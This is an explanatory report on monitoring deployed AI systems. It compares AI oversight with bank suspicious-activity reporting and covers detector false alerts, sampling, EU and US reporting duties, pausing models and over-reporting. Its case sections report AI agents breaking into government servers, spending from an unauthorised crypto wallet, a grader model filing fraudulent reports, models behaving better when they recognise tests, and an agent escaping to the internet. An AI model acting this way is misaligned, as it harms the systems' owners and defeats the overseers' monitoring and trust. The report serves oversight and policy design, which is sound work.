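For decades, most of the alerts that bank staff review have not led to a report. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018. In the previous year, those institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. Consultants and software vendors commonly say that 90% to 95% of alerts are false, which is roughly consistent with the survey.

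The banks' figures give the share of alerts that are false, whereas the 0.5% in the coding example is the share of harmless sessions that the detector flags. People often call both the "false positive rate", and a vendor can make a detector sound excellent by quoting the share of harmless sessions flagged when the buyer cares about the share of alerts that are false. By the banks' measure, 99.9% of the first detector's alerts are false, as are about 93% of those that pass the second stage. Reviewers using the two-stage system would therefore find slightly more real cases per alert than the bank analysts in the survey did.

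The comparison is rough. A bank files a report on suspicion, so some of the 640,000 reports concerned innocent people, and some of the alerts that analysts closed concerned criminals. Some reports also start with a branch employee rather than an alert. The institute was campaigning for lighter rules, so it had an interest in showing waste. Still, the survey suggests that an organisation with enough money and people can run for years on alerts that are 96% false, though it does not show that analysts were still paying attention after two dozen false ones.

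AI developers have one advantage over banks in bringing the number down. A bank seldom learns whether a report led anywhere, so its staff tune their software using their own earlier suspicions. When the coding agent deletes the wrong files, the customer usually notices within days and reports it. A developer that links these complaints to session logs gets confirmed cases, the most useful data for tuning a detector. Developers don't have this advantage for slow harms such as dependency.

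### How many clean sessions are enough

Unlike alerts, random samples show how common a fault could be when nobody has found one. If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen sessions are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To say with 95% confidence that a fault is rarer than 1 in 10,000, a company's staff must read about 30,000 random sessions and find no faults.

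At 400 sessions a day, that takes 75 days. But the coding agent's serious faults are much rarer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. To show that they occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000, which is 10 faulty sessions a day, staff would need to read 600,000 sessions without finding one. That would take about four years. The agent will have had many new versions by then, and each one weakens the evidence from the version before it.

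The rule also assumes that readers recognise every fault they see. If they spot only half, they need 60,000 clean sessions instead of 30,000. If they find a single fault, they need about 47,000 sessions to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. The sample also has to be random. The coding agent's staff spend most of their time on sessions that touch live data, so a clean month gives them very little evidence about the rest. Random reading therefore works well for bounding the rate of common faults and finding unexpected ones, but for rare disasters a company has to depend on targeted searches, complaints and limits on what the agent can do.

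### Tests that the model recognises

Models may behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model recognised many of its test environments as tests and then generally behaved unusually well.

Good results from repeated tests and automated audits are weaker evidence than they look, though bad results still count. This makes records of real use more valuable, and a company can compare them with the test results. If an agent oversteps its permissions in 1 of 10,000 test sessions but in 1 of 500 comparable real ones, something is wrong with the tests, the agent or both, and the gap itself deserves an investigation.

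Live data cannot fully replace tests. A company should learn how its benefits assistant answers a question about an eviction due tomorrow before a real customer asks one. Without tests, the first customers to use a new version would also suffer from its faults.

### Privacy

The more a company relies on live data, the more it sees of its customers' lives, and the more Ansari's doubts about the legal position matter. Live data can also include business secrets, such as contracts that a firm pastes into a chatbot but may not want the model's host to read.

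False alerts strengthen the privacy objection. Even if staff read conversations only after an alert, the single detector above would have them reading the sessions of 10,000 innocent users a day, or 3.65 million a year. Adding the second stage would cut that to about 36,500 a year, so a more precise detector protects privacy as well as saving money. Software would still read everything, and some users will object to that even if no person reads their conversations.

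Stein and colleagues identify two ways to study usage data directly. People can agree to donate their conversations, or a company can anonymise the data and use privacy-preserving analysis. People who use a chatbot to plan a fraud, or who are ashamed of how much they depend on it, are unlikely to donate. Anonymised summaries cover everyone but can hide rare cases. To catch those cases, a company has to be able to trace a summary back to a session, and privacy then depends on who may do that, on what grounds, and how soon the company deletes the log.

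Most people put up with banks watching everybody's payments without asking, but that may not justify watching conversations with AI models, which reveal more. Banks also watch because the law requires it, and the law limits what they may do with what they find. An AI company that keeps conversations for safety might later use them for training or advertising, or have to hand them to the police.

The objection is most serious for companion and medical chatbots. A reasonable arrangement for these would be to screen conversations automatically, have people read them only when there are signs of grave harm, keep them for a short time, and record every time an employee opens one. This would miss things, and some faults would be found only when a user complained, which is a good reason to make complaining easy.

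### The European duty to monitor

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that put them on the market under their own names, to monitor those systems after release. Under Article 72, reproduced in *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, a provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk and, where relevant, cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documentation. Financial institutions whose internal processes already fall under financial services law may build the plan into those processes for certain systems.

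Deployers may supply the data, which matters because the provider of a benefits assistant cannot see who was evicted. But the article's test is whether a system meets the Act's requirements, and a system can meet them and still depart from its behaviour profile. The article would not cover the shoe shop's agent, since selling shoes is not a high-risk use.

The duty has little practical effect so far. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, but the high-risk requirements do not start until December 2027 at the earliest, and a provider can hardly monitor compliance with them before then. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the requirements, exempts systems already on the market when they start unless the design changes significantly,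 although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits assistant that launched this year could therefore run for almost four years before the duty applied to it.

The content of the plan is also unsettled. The European Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template by February 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the Commission must now issue only guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, but that providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan. That leaves providers three months before the first deadline. Technical standards are late as well. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

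The most advanced general-purpose models come under separate rules, which already apply. Their developers can follow a code of practice, which its chairs call a voluntary tool in *AI Act Documents*. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) asks signatories to gather information on a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects after release. It lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, privacy-preserving logs, and monitoring of reasoning that outsiders cannot see. A company that uses its own model in its products must monitor it there too.

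Parts of the code resemble a behaviour profile with trigger events. Before release, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on how it expects people to use the model and how it intends the model to behave. The report must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for the model's safety would no longer hold. Monitoring is supposed to show when those conditions have occurred and the report needs updating.

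The code also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already judged acceptable. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are stronger than those a bank's outside testers usually get.

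CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office was still discussing with signatories how information on real-world use could support this monitoring. Neither Article 72 nor the code's section on monitoring sets a sample size, an acceptable rate of false alerts or a time limit for reviewing alerts. A developer that reads hundreds of sessions a day and one that mostly waits for complaints could therefore plausibly both comply.

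## From finding to action: restriction, withdrawal and reports to an authority

After an investigation, a company has to decide whether to restrict the deployment and whether to report it to an authority. Staff often have to make both decisions before they know what went wrong, so any rule for these decisions has to specify how much evidence and how much harm are enough to act.

### Anomaly, suspicion, hazard and incident

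An anomaly is a departure from the behaviour profile, whatever the cause. The shoe shop's refund rate was an anomaly when the software flagged it. A suspicion is a person's belief that something is wrong after they have looked for an innocent explanation and not found a convincing one. A hazard is a fault or event that could have caused harm but didn't, and an incident is one that caused harm. The OECD separates hazards from incidents in much the same way.

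"Anomaly" and "suspicion" describe what somebody knows, while "hazard" and "incident" describe what happened or could happen, so one case can need a term from each pair. If a patient dies after following a chatbot's advice and nobody knows yet whether the advice was to blame, there is a suspicion of an incident. An access token that lets an agent delete a whole account is a hazard but not a suspicion, because anyone can check what the token allows.

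OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, distinguishes anomalies from suspicions. The monitor checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it takes a consequential action, such as transferring sensitive data. A flag means the agent's actions need review, but it does not establish that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed.

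| Case | Best label | Why it is borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds triple because a batch of boots has split soles | Anomaly | The agent did its job, though the shop still wants to know |
| A companion chatbot's user stops seeing friends | Suspicion of an incident | The chatbot may have kept to its profile, and the user might have withdrawn anyway |
| The clinic's assistant recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse notices | Hazard | No patient came to harm, but only because of the nurse |
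| An agent deletes a live database, which the host later recovers | Incident | The data came back, but the customers had already lost a day's work |
| An agent breaks into a government server and reads a list of files | Incident, if breaking in is itself a harm | Nobody lost anything |

The last row matters most in practice. If only injury and loss count as harm, the break-in counts only as a hazard. Criminal law generally treats breaking into a computer as an offence even if the intruder takes nothing, and a reporting rule could likewise count the break-in itself as harm.

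### The suspicious activity report as a legal design

A US bank must file a SAR when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction makes no sense for this customer and has no reasonable explanation. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, the duty also covers a bank that failed to draw an obvious conclusion. The florist's deposits easily meet this test, since splitting cash into sums of $9,000 to avoid a currency transaction report is a crime even if the cash was earned legally.

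The bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect, it can take up to 30 more days to identify one. An automatic alert doesn't normally start the 30-day period, but a review that gives staff grounds for suspicion does. If the crime is still going on and needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone the police.

Nobody at the bank may tell the florist that a report exists, and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. This has made some banks nervous about telling customers anything. On 2 September 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators issued a joint statement on this issue, which did not change the law. As Morrison Foerster expl-ains, a bank must keep secret the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but it may discuss the transactions and documents behind the report. It may ask a customer what a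 payment was for or where the money came from. So the branch could ask the florist about the market stall before and after the bank filed its report.

The law also protects the bank and its staff from lawsuits over the report. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the bank must have acted in good faith.

### Which features suit a model

The suspicion standard applies fairly well to AI, at least between companies that share a model, because each may hold one inconclusive case. The dollar amount is a poor fit because a wrong dose of a drug, for example, has no transaction value. A threshold for AI would have to use something like the reversibility and reach scores that set the risk tier.

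The 30 days a bank has to file a report is too long for a fault that exists in every copy of a model. If a model goes wrong 200 times a day, 6,000 more cases would occur before that deadline, compared with 600 under a 72-hour deadline. The first report will contain mistakes if the deadline is short, so the rule should let the company correct it later.

Secrecy has an obvious purpose in banking, where a customer who hears about a report can move the money and destroy the papers. It also protects innocent customers from gossip. A model has no money to move. But secrecy still has some uses:

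- If the cause might be a fraudster who has found wording that tricks the agent, the suspect is a person, and a warning would help them.
- If the fault is a security hole, publishing the details before someone closes it invites attacks.
- An agent that can search the company's email could come across the notes of an investigation into its own conduct, and behave differently while people are watching. Investigators should keep those notes somewhere it cannot read.

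The developer should still tell deployers about the fault so that they can protect their customers. The distinction in the joint statement suggests a reasonable rule, under which the developer would disclose what the model did and what to switch off, but withhold the attack wording, the names of users and how the detector works.

The protection from lawsuits that banks get for reporting needs the most change. Because a developer mostly reports on its own product, the same protection could stop a person injured by that product from suing. A narrower version would bar lawyers from using the report itself as an admission of fault but let them use the logs and other evidence. Neither the developer nor the injured person would then lose much when the developer reports.

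### The AI reporting duties

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with its weights or their theft; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, police or another suitable authority | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
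| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | The state's AI office | Broadly follows California |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | The market surveillance authority where it happened | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
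| EU AI Act and code of practice, most advanced general-purpose models | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; in the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As above |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both Californian and European law, and uses "systemic risk" for the most severe risks under either. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. This limit matters because OpenAI's most serious known cases began in its own research systems.

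### Should suspicion be enough?

Most of these duties begin only after harm has occurred, whereas a SAR requires just suspicion. The European rules require a company to report once its system has probably contributed, but a death, a loss or some other serious breach must already have happened. California's provision on deception is the main exception, because it covers a hazard that has not yet caused harm, though only a grave one.

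A duty to report incidents is easier to define and enforce than a duty to report suspicions. A court can establish whether a patient died, but two competent engineers can disagree about whether an odd log is suspicious. Models also behave oddly often enough to produce many reports. In the earlier example, the coding agent's two-stage monitor leaves 108 alerts a day. If staff found a tenth of them suspicious, this one product would generate nearly 4,000 reports a year. Banking shows that an authority can easily receive more reports than it can use. A duty to report suspicions also gives developers a reason not to look, because a company that reads more sessions will have more suspicions to report. A "reason to suspect" standard counters this only if an inspector can show what the company should have noticed.

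On the other hand, waiting for harm before acting loses much of the benefit of pooling reports from many deployers. When the possible harm is permanent, the first incident may be the one the rule was meant to prevent. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason.

It seems better to require prompt reports of incidents and of a short list of easily recognised hazards, such as an agent getting past someone else's access controls or interfering with its own monitoring. Companies could report counts of other suspicions every three months, and the authority could ask for the files behind any count that looked strange. The list would need regular revision and would still miss hazards nobody had thought to include.

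### The Australian Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It was an internal agent, not a customer's deployment, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, but it had a task, tools and a connection to other people's servers.

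According to OpenAI, the model found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read patient records or deleted anything. The case is a hazard if harm means a leak of patients' data, but an incident if harm includes unauthorised access to a government server. The second definition is more sensible, because an agent that can write one small file on a server may be able to write others.

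OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review, which banks call a lookback, of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

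| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 |
| From that record to the email | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

If a bank's 30-day deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI's email would have met it with a day to spare. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, and a 72-hour one on 15 August. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because these reporting deadlines run from when the company discovers the problem.

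It is also doubtful that any of the AI duties applied. Nobody died or was injured, the model does not appear to have deceived OpenAI, and New York's law had not taken effect. The European code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches comes closest to applying, but the victim was in Australia and the model was internal. The Australian government now plans an AI safety law for 2027.

A law that only set a deadline would not address the nine days lost in Canberra. Whoever receives the report also needs a staffed address, the power to ask questions, and a list of who else to inform. An embargo of a few days, with a fixed end, would deal with two other concerns. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and other attackers might have used the same weakness before the agency closed it.

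### OpenAI's published cases

The breach became public during a broader argument about what OpenAI should disclose. Its agents had filled a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported that its leaders had known for weeks. The European code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident falls into neither category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. On 16 September OpenAI published six other cases and a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The policy covers unexpected or concerning behaviour by a model, so OpenAI can publish a case that harmed nobody. The company also introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

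By 16 October the total was 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the cases dated from May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. Three of them show how much the choice of trigger matters:

- An internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Its written reasoning repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. OpenAI rated the case critical. It is an incident only if unauthorised access counts as harm, and California's law would probably not cover it.
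- On 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment to finish a task. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". This is an incident on any ordinary definition, but a $5,000 threshold might exclude it, and the reasoning is more worrying than the sum.
- On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. This is a hazard, and the nearest of the three to California's provision on deception. To file under that provision, OpenAI would have to decide that its own model had shown materially greater catastrophic risk.

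The hospital case also shows why detection took so long. Another model was grading the agent's answers and marked some of them correct. An automated grader that checks only whether an answer is right can miss how the agent got it.

Voluntary publication has already told outsiders more than the legal duties would have, but they have no way to know what is missing. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports that the state sued on 16 November, alleging at least 80 incidents, of which the company had disclosed only 28. The state may be counting differently from OpenAI, and no court has tested the number. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. Its main example is a July attack by hundreds of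 OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which is a good reason to let victims report incidents as well as developers.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). Bank supervisors treat obstruction as an offence in its own right. In July 2026, New York's Department of Financial Services, which also houses the state's AI office, obtained $50 million from Sweden's Swedbank for withholding information from it. Morrison Foerster note that the penalty was for this lack of candour, not for the bank's underlying conduct on money laundering.

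### Restricting a deployment

A company doesn't have to wait for an authority before it acts, and it has several choices short of withdrawing the model.

| Action | At the shoe shop | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Added check | Staff approve every refund | After a few weeks staff may approve without reading |
| Reduced permissions | The agent looks up orders but cannot refund | Harm done through words |
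| Earlier version | The shop restores last month's instructions or model | Refunds already paid, mistaken notes in the agent's memory, and the old version's own faults |
| Suspension | Staff answer every message themselves | Customers wait longer |
| Withdrawal | The developer retires the model version everywhere | Shops with no problem lose it too |

The cheaper actions need much less evidence. Suppose the average wrong refund costs the shop $90. When the refund rate rises from 4% to 15% of 300 orders, the agent pays about 33 extra refunds a day, or nearly $3,000. Staff could check all 45 refunds before approving them in three hours, for about $75. Suspending the agent would mean answering 300 customers by hand, for perhaps $1,250. If staff catch every wrong refund, checking is worth the cost when the chance that the extra refunds are wrong is above about 2.5%, while suspension is worth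 it only above about 42%. The shop should add this check on the day of the alert and investigate afterwards.

The answer changes when the harm is permanent. For the coding agent, losing one database could be worse than months of approvals, so the company should remove its power to delete things even on weak evidence of a problem, and restore it only on strong evidence that the agent is safe.

Going back to an earlier version works only if the company has kept one that still runs. OpenAI had kept one, so it was able to reverse its flattering GPT-4o update in about a day. Before reverting, staff should save the logs, the instructions, the agent's memory and a copy of the current set-up, because the reversal may destroy evidence of what caused the fault.

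### Halting a model

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the pause. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that software now alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically if a research model reaches the internet. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, while working to meet its safety standards.

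OpenAI carries out the halt through a system called Control Room. The system connects all the jobs that run models on the company's research computers, and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Output also stops if Control Room fails. At a bank, payments usually continue when the monitoring software goes down. Stopping by default suits research, where no customer is waiting. If the benefits assistant stopped, a claimant could miss a deadline, so the agency would need a telephone line ready to take over.

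Under procedures that OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). At worst, a model could continue for about an hour after detection. A pause at that point would have cut short the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, but it would have come too late for PocketOS, where only a limit that applied before the deletion would have worked.

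The 30-minute rule also reverses a bank's usual default. A bank generally keeps a suspicious account open until somebody decides to close it, whereas the training run stops unless somebody can clear it. That is a good rule where stopping does little harm. If it applied to a product with millions of users, anyone who could trigger a false alarm could shut down the service.

### Who should have the power to decide

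Closing a bank account is mostly the bank's decision, though police sometimes ask in writing for an account to stay open so that they can monitor it. An AI developer can help investigators more by withdrawing a faulty model from users and keeping a copy running in isolation, where engineers can reproduce the fault without putting anyone at risk.

Different companies hold different powers over a deployed model. The shoe shop can remove its agent's right to issue refunds, and should not need the developer's permission. Only the developer can correct the model itself, and only the developer or the host can withdraw it from everyone. Each company should make it easier to pause a deployment than to resume it. Any engineer on duty should be able to pause a high-tier deployment, and the decision to resume should belong to somebody whose pay does not depend on the product's sales. At a well-run bank,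 the compliance officer has similar independence in deciding whether to file a SAR.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this. Three days before OpenAI's September pause ended, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Models and their safeguards must also pass a review before moving from research to staff use, and again before release. Employees can propose a safety incident for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. But the group is part of OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has decided against disclosure.

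An authority therefore needs some power of its own. The European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. California is asking a court to order safeguards, and it filed its suit four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Even if the state wins, this process is far too slow for an emergency.

The objection to a faster power is that officials can be wrong or act for political reasons, such as switching off a chatbot because it embarrasses the government. British banking law offers a possible compromise. A bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make it. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal normally blocks the payment for 31 days, after which the agency needs a court's permission to extend the block. An AI authority could similarly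 suspend one model version, or preferably one permission, for a couple of weeks. It would have to publish its reasons and go to court for any extension.

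## Over-reporting: how authorities come to be flooded

An authority that can suspend a model depends largely on reports to learn which one to suspend. Australian officials had too few reports and learned of the Medicare break-in months late. Financial authorities receive too many, millions a year, and banks file many of them to protect themselves.

Defensive filing means reporting to avoid blame, whether or not the reporter thinks the report will help anyone. The compliance officer at the florist's bank knows that a regulator may fine the bank for failing to file a SAR, but that nobody will fine it for filing an unnecessary one, so the officer files in doubtful cases.

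Suppose an authority can investigate 50 cases a year. Banks send it 50 carefully selected reports, 15 of which concern real crimes, and it finds all 15. Then the banks grow nervous and send 500 reports, 19 of which concern real crimes. The authority now has reports on four more crimes, but if it picks 50 of the 500 at random, it will find only about two. To match its old result, it would have to include 15 of the 19 in its 50, which means redoing the selection the banks used to do while knowing less about the customers than the banks do.

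### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

The economist Előd Takáts turned this problem into a formal model. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, describes a game between one bank and the government, with five steps:

1. Chance determines whether a money transfer is legal or laundering. Most are legal.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it gets a signal, high or low, that is usually right but never certain.
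3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

The bank knows more than the government but cannot fit everything it knows into a short report, and nobody can check afterwards what the bank saw. The bank can also be fined for failing to report, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

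In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 transfers are laundering, and the signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is then high for 1,080 transfers, including 90 of the laundering transfers, and low for 8,920, including the other 10. Monitoring costs the bank $5 per transfer, and each report costs it $100. The government proves 1% of the laundering that nobody reports.

A low-signal transfer has a 1 in 892 chance of being laundering, and if it is, the government has a 1 in 100 chance of proving it. Reporting such a transfer is worth $100 to the bank only if the fine exceeds about $8.9 million. If the fine is below about $176,000, the bank does better to skip monitoring and risk the fine. Between those two amounts, the bank monitors every transfer and reports only the suspicious ones.

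| What the bank reports | Number of reports | Share that concern laundering | Crimes the government proves, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | None | 9 |
| High-signal transfers | 1,080 | 8.3% | 67 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 1% | 9 |

In the model, the government's best investigative effort is proportional to the chance that a transfer is criminal. When reports are informative, the government investigates reported transfers hard enough to uncover about three-quarters of the laundering among them. When the bank reports everything, the government has to treat all transfers alike, as if it had no reports. Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first and later fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that very high tax rates bring in less revenue.

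The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. If laundering became a quarter more harmful, the government would investigate a quarter more, and a bank that didn't report would be more likely to be fined. The bank would then start reporting everything once the fine reached about $7.1 million, instead of $8.9 million. On this reasoning, Congress was wrong to raise penalties after the attacks of September 2001.

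Takáts proposes three remedies. The government can lower the fines, promise banks with a good reporting record a period without fines, or charge a fee for each report. The reason for a fee is that every report makes the others a little less informative, an effect the bank otherwise ignores. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, because they are meant to make banks hesitate before filing a report.

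The result depends heavily on the assumption that the government sees only whether a report exists. A real SAR contains a written account, and an investigator can often use it to tell a strong report from a weak one. Extra reports do less harm when the authority is better at sorting them.

### Does the model fit real banks?

Takáts found a pattern in American data that fits the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN worried that institutions saw more filing as "the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny".

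This evidence is suggestive at best, because investigators had new priorities after September 2001 and a few years of national totals are not enough to separate the effect of fines from that of other changes. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers the remedies as suggestions for debate.

Better data from Italy suggest the opposite. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential records of inspections and of the number and quality of each bank's reports. They compared the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authority followed up with some kind of action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that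 pressure helps until it becomes excessive. It shows that more pressure and more reports can mean more information, and that Italian banks had probably not reached the point where they would report everything.

The form of the duty also affects how many reports banks file. Under a rule-based duty, such as the currency transaction report (CTR), a bank reports every transaction above a fixed amount. Under a risk-based duty, such as the SAR, it reports what it judges suspicious. Governments hoped that relying on judgment would produce fewer and better reports. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, a 2009 comparison by Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden, found that in most countries the number rose and the quality fell, because banks feared punishment for a wrong judgment. The Netherlands was an exception, with fewer and better reports, which the paper attributed to a more cooperative relationship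 between Dutch regulators and firms. A comparison of a handful of countries that differ in many ways cannot prove that explanation, but it suggests that asking for judgment will not reduce the volume if the authority punishes honest misjudgments.

### Twenty-six million reports a year

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) and 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs), up from 4.3 million and 20.6 million three years earlier. Reading each SAR for ten minutes would take about 450 people working full-time for a year, and investigating each for twenty hours would take more than 50,000.

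Nobody knows how many of these reports are defensive, because banks don't label them that way. King & Spalding's *FinCEN Relaxes Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements via Four New FAQs* says that unnecessary SARs are flooding regulators, but it gives no figure, and law firms have clients who want to file fewer reports. Researchers have instead tried to count how many reports anyone uses.

In 2017 Europol, the EU's police agency, found that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006. In a 2018 survey of American banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, among banks that kept track. This figure doesn't count reports that police read without contacting the bank.

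The most thorough study is *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Institutions filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened or downloaded about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal in that time. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. During 2023, agencies accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports through the portal and their own systems combined.

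Access is a rough measure of use, because an officer can download 5,000 reports and read none, or read the important fields in a list of search results without leaving any record. Agencies accessed 52% of the reports that named more than fifty people or businesses, compared with 2.3% of those that named one to five. This may simply be because the long reports match more searches, and some officers complained that those reports were hard to interpret.

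Inflation explains part of the growth in currency transaction reports. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972, when that was an unusual amount of cash. By 2023 the equivalent was about $72,880. A threshold that kept up with prices would have cut the number of these reports by at least 90% in every year GAO examined.

Banks also file CTRs they could avoid. The rules let them exempt certain ordinary businesses, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that exempting a customer cost more and carried more compliance risk than filing. FinCEN's estimates imply that a CTR costs about $3.40, while some banks estimate $10 to $81. Even at $81 a report, a bank may prefer to keep filing on a supermarket every week rather than have to justify stopping to an examiner.

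### The case for an archive

Police and prosecutors search the reports for a name when they already have a suspect, rather than reading them in the order they arrive. A report that nobody has opened in five years may become useful in the sixth, and nobody can tell in advance which reports will.

Investigators say they rely on this archive. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72% had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Agencies searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31% more than in 2014. They generally opposed higher reporting thresholds because they expected to lose information.

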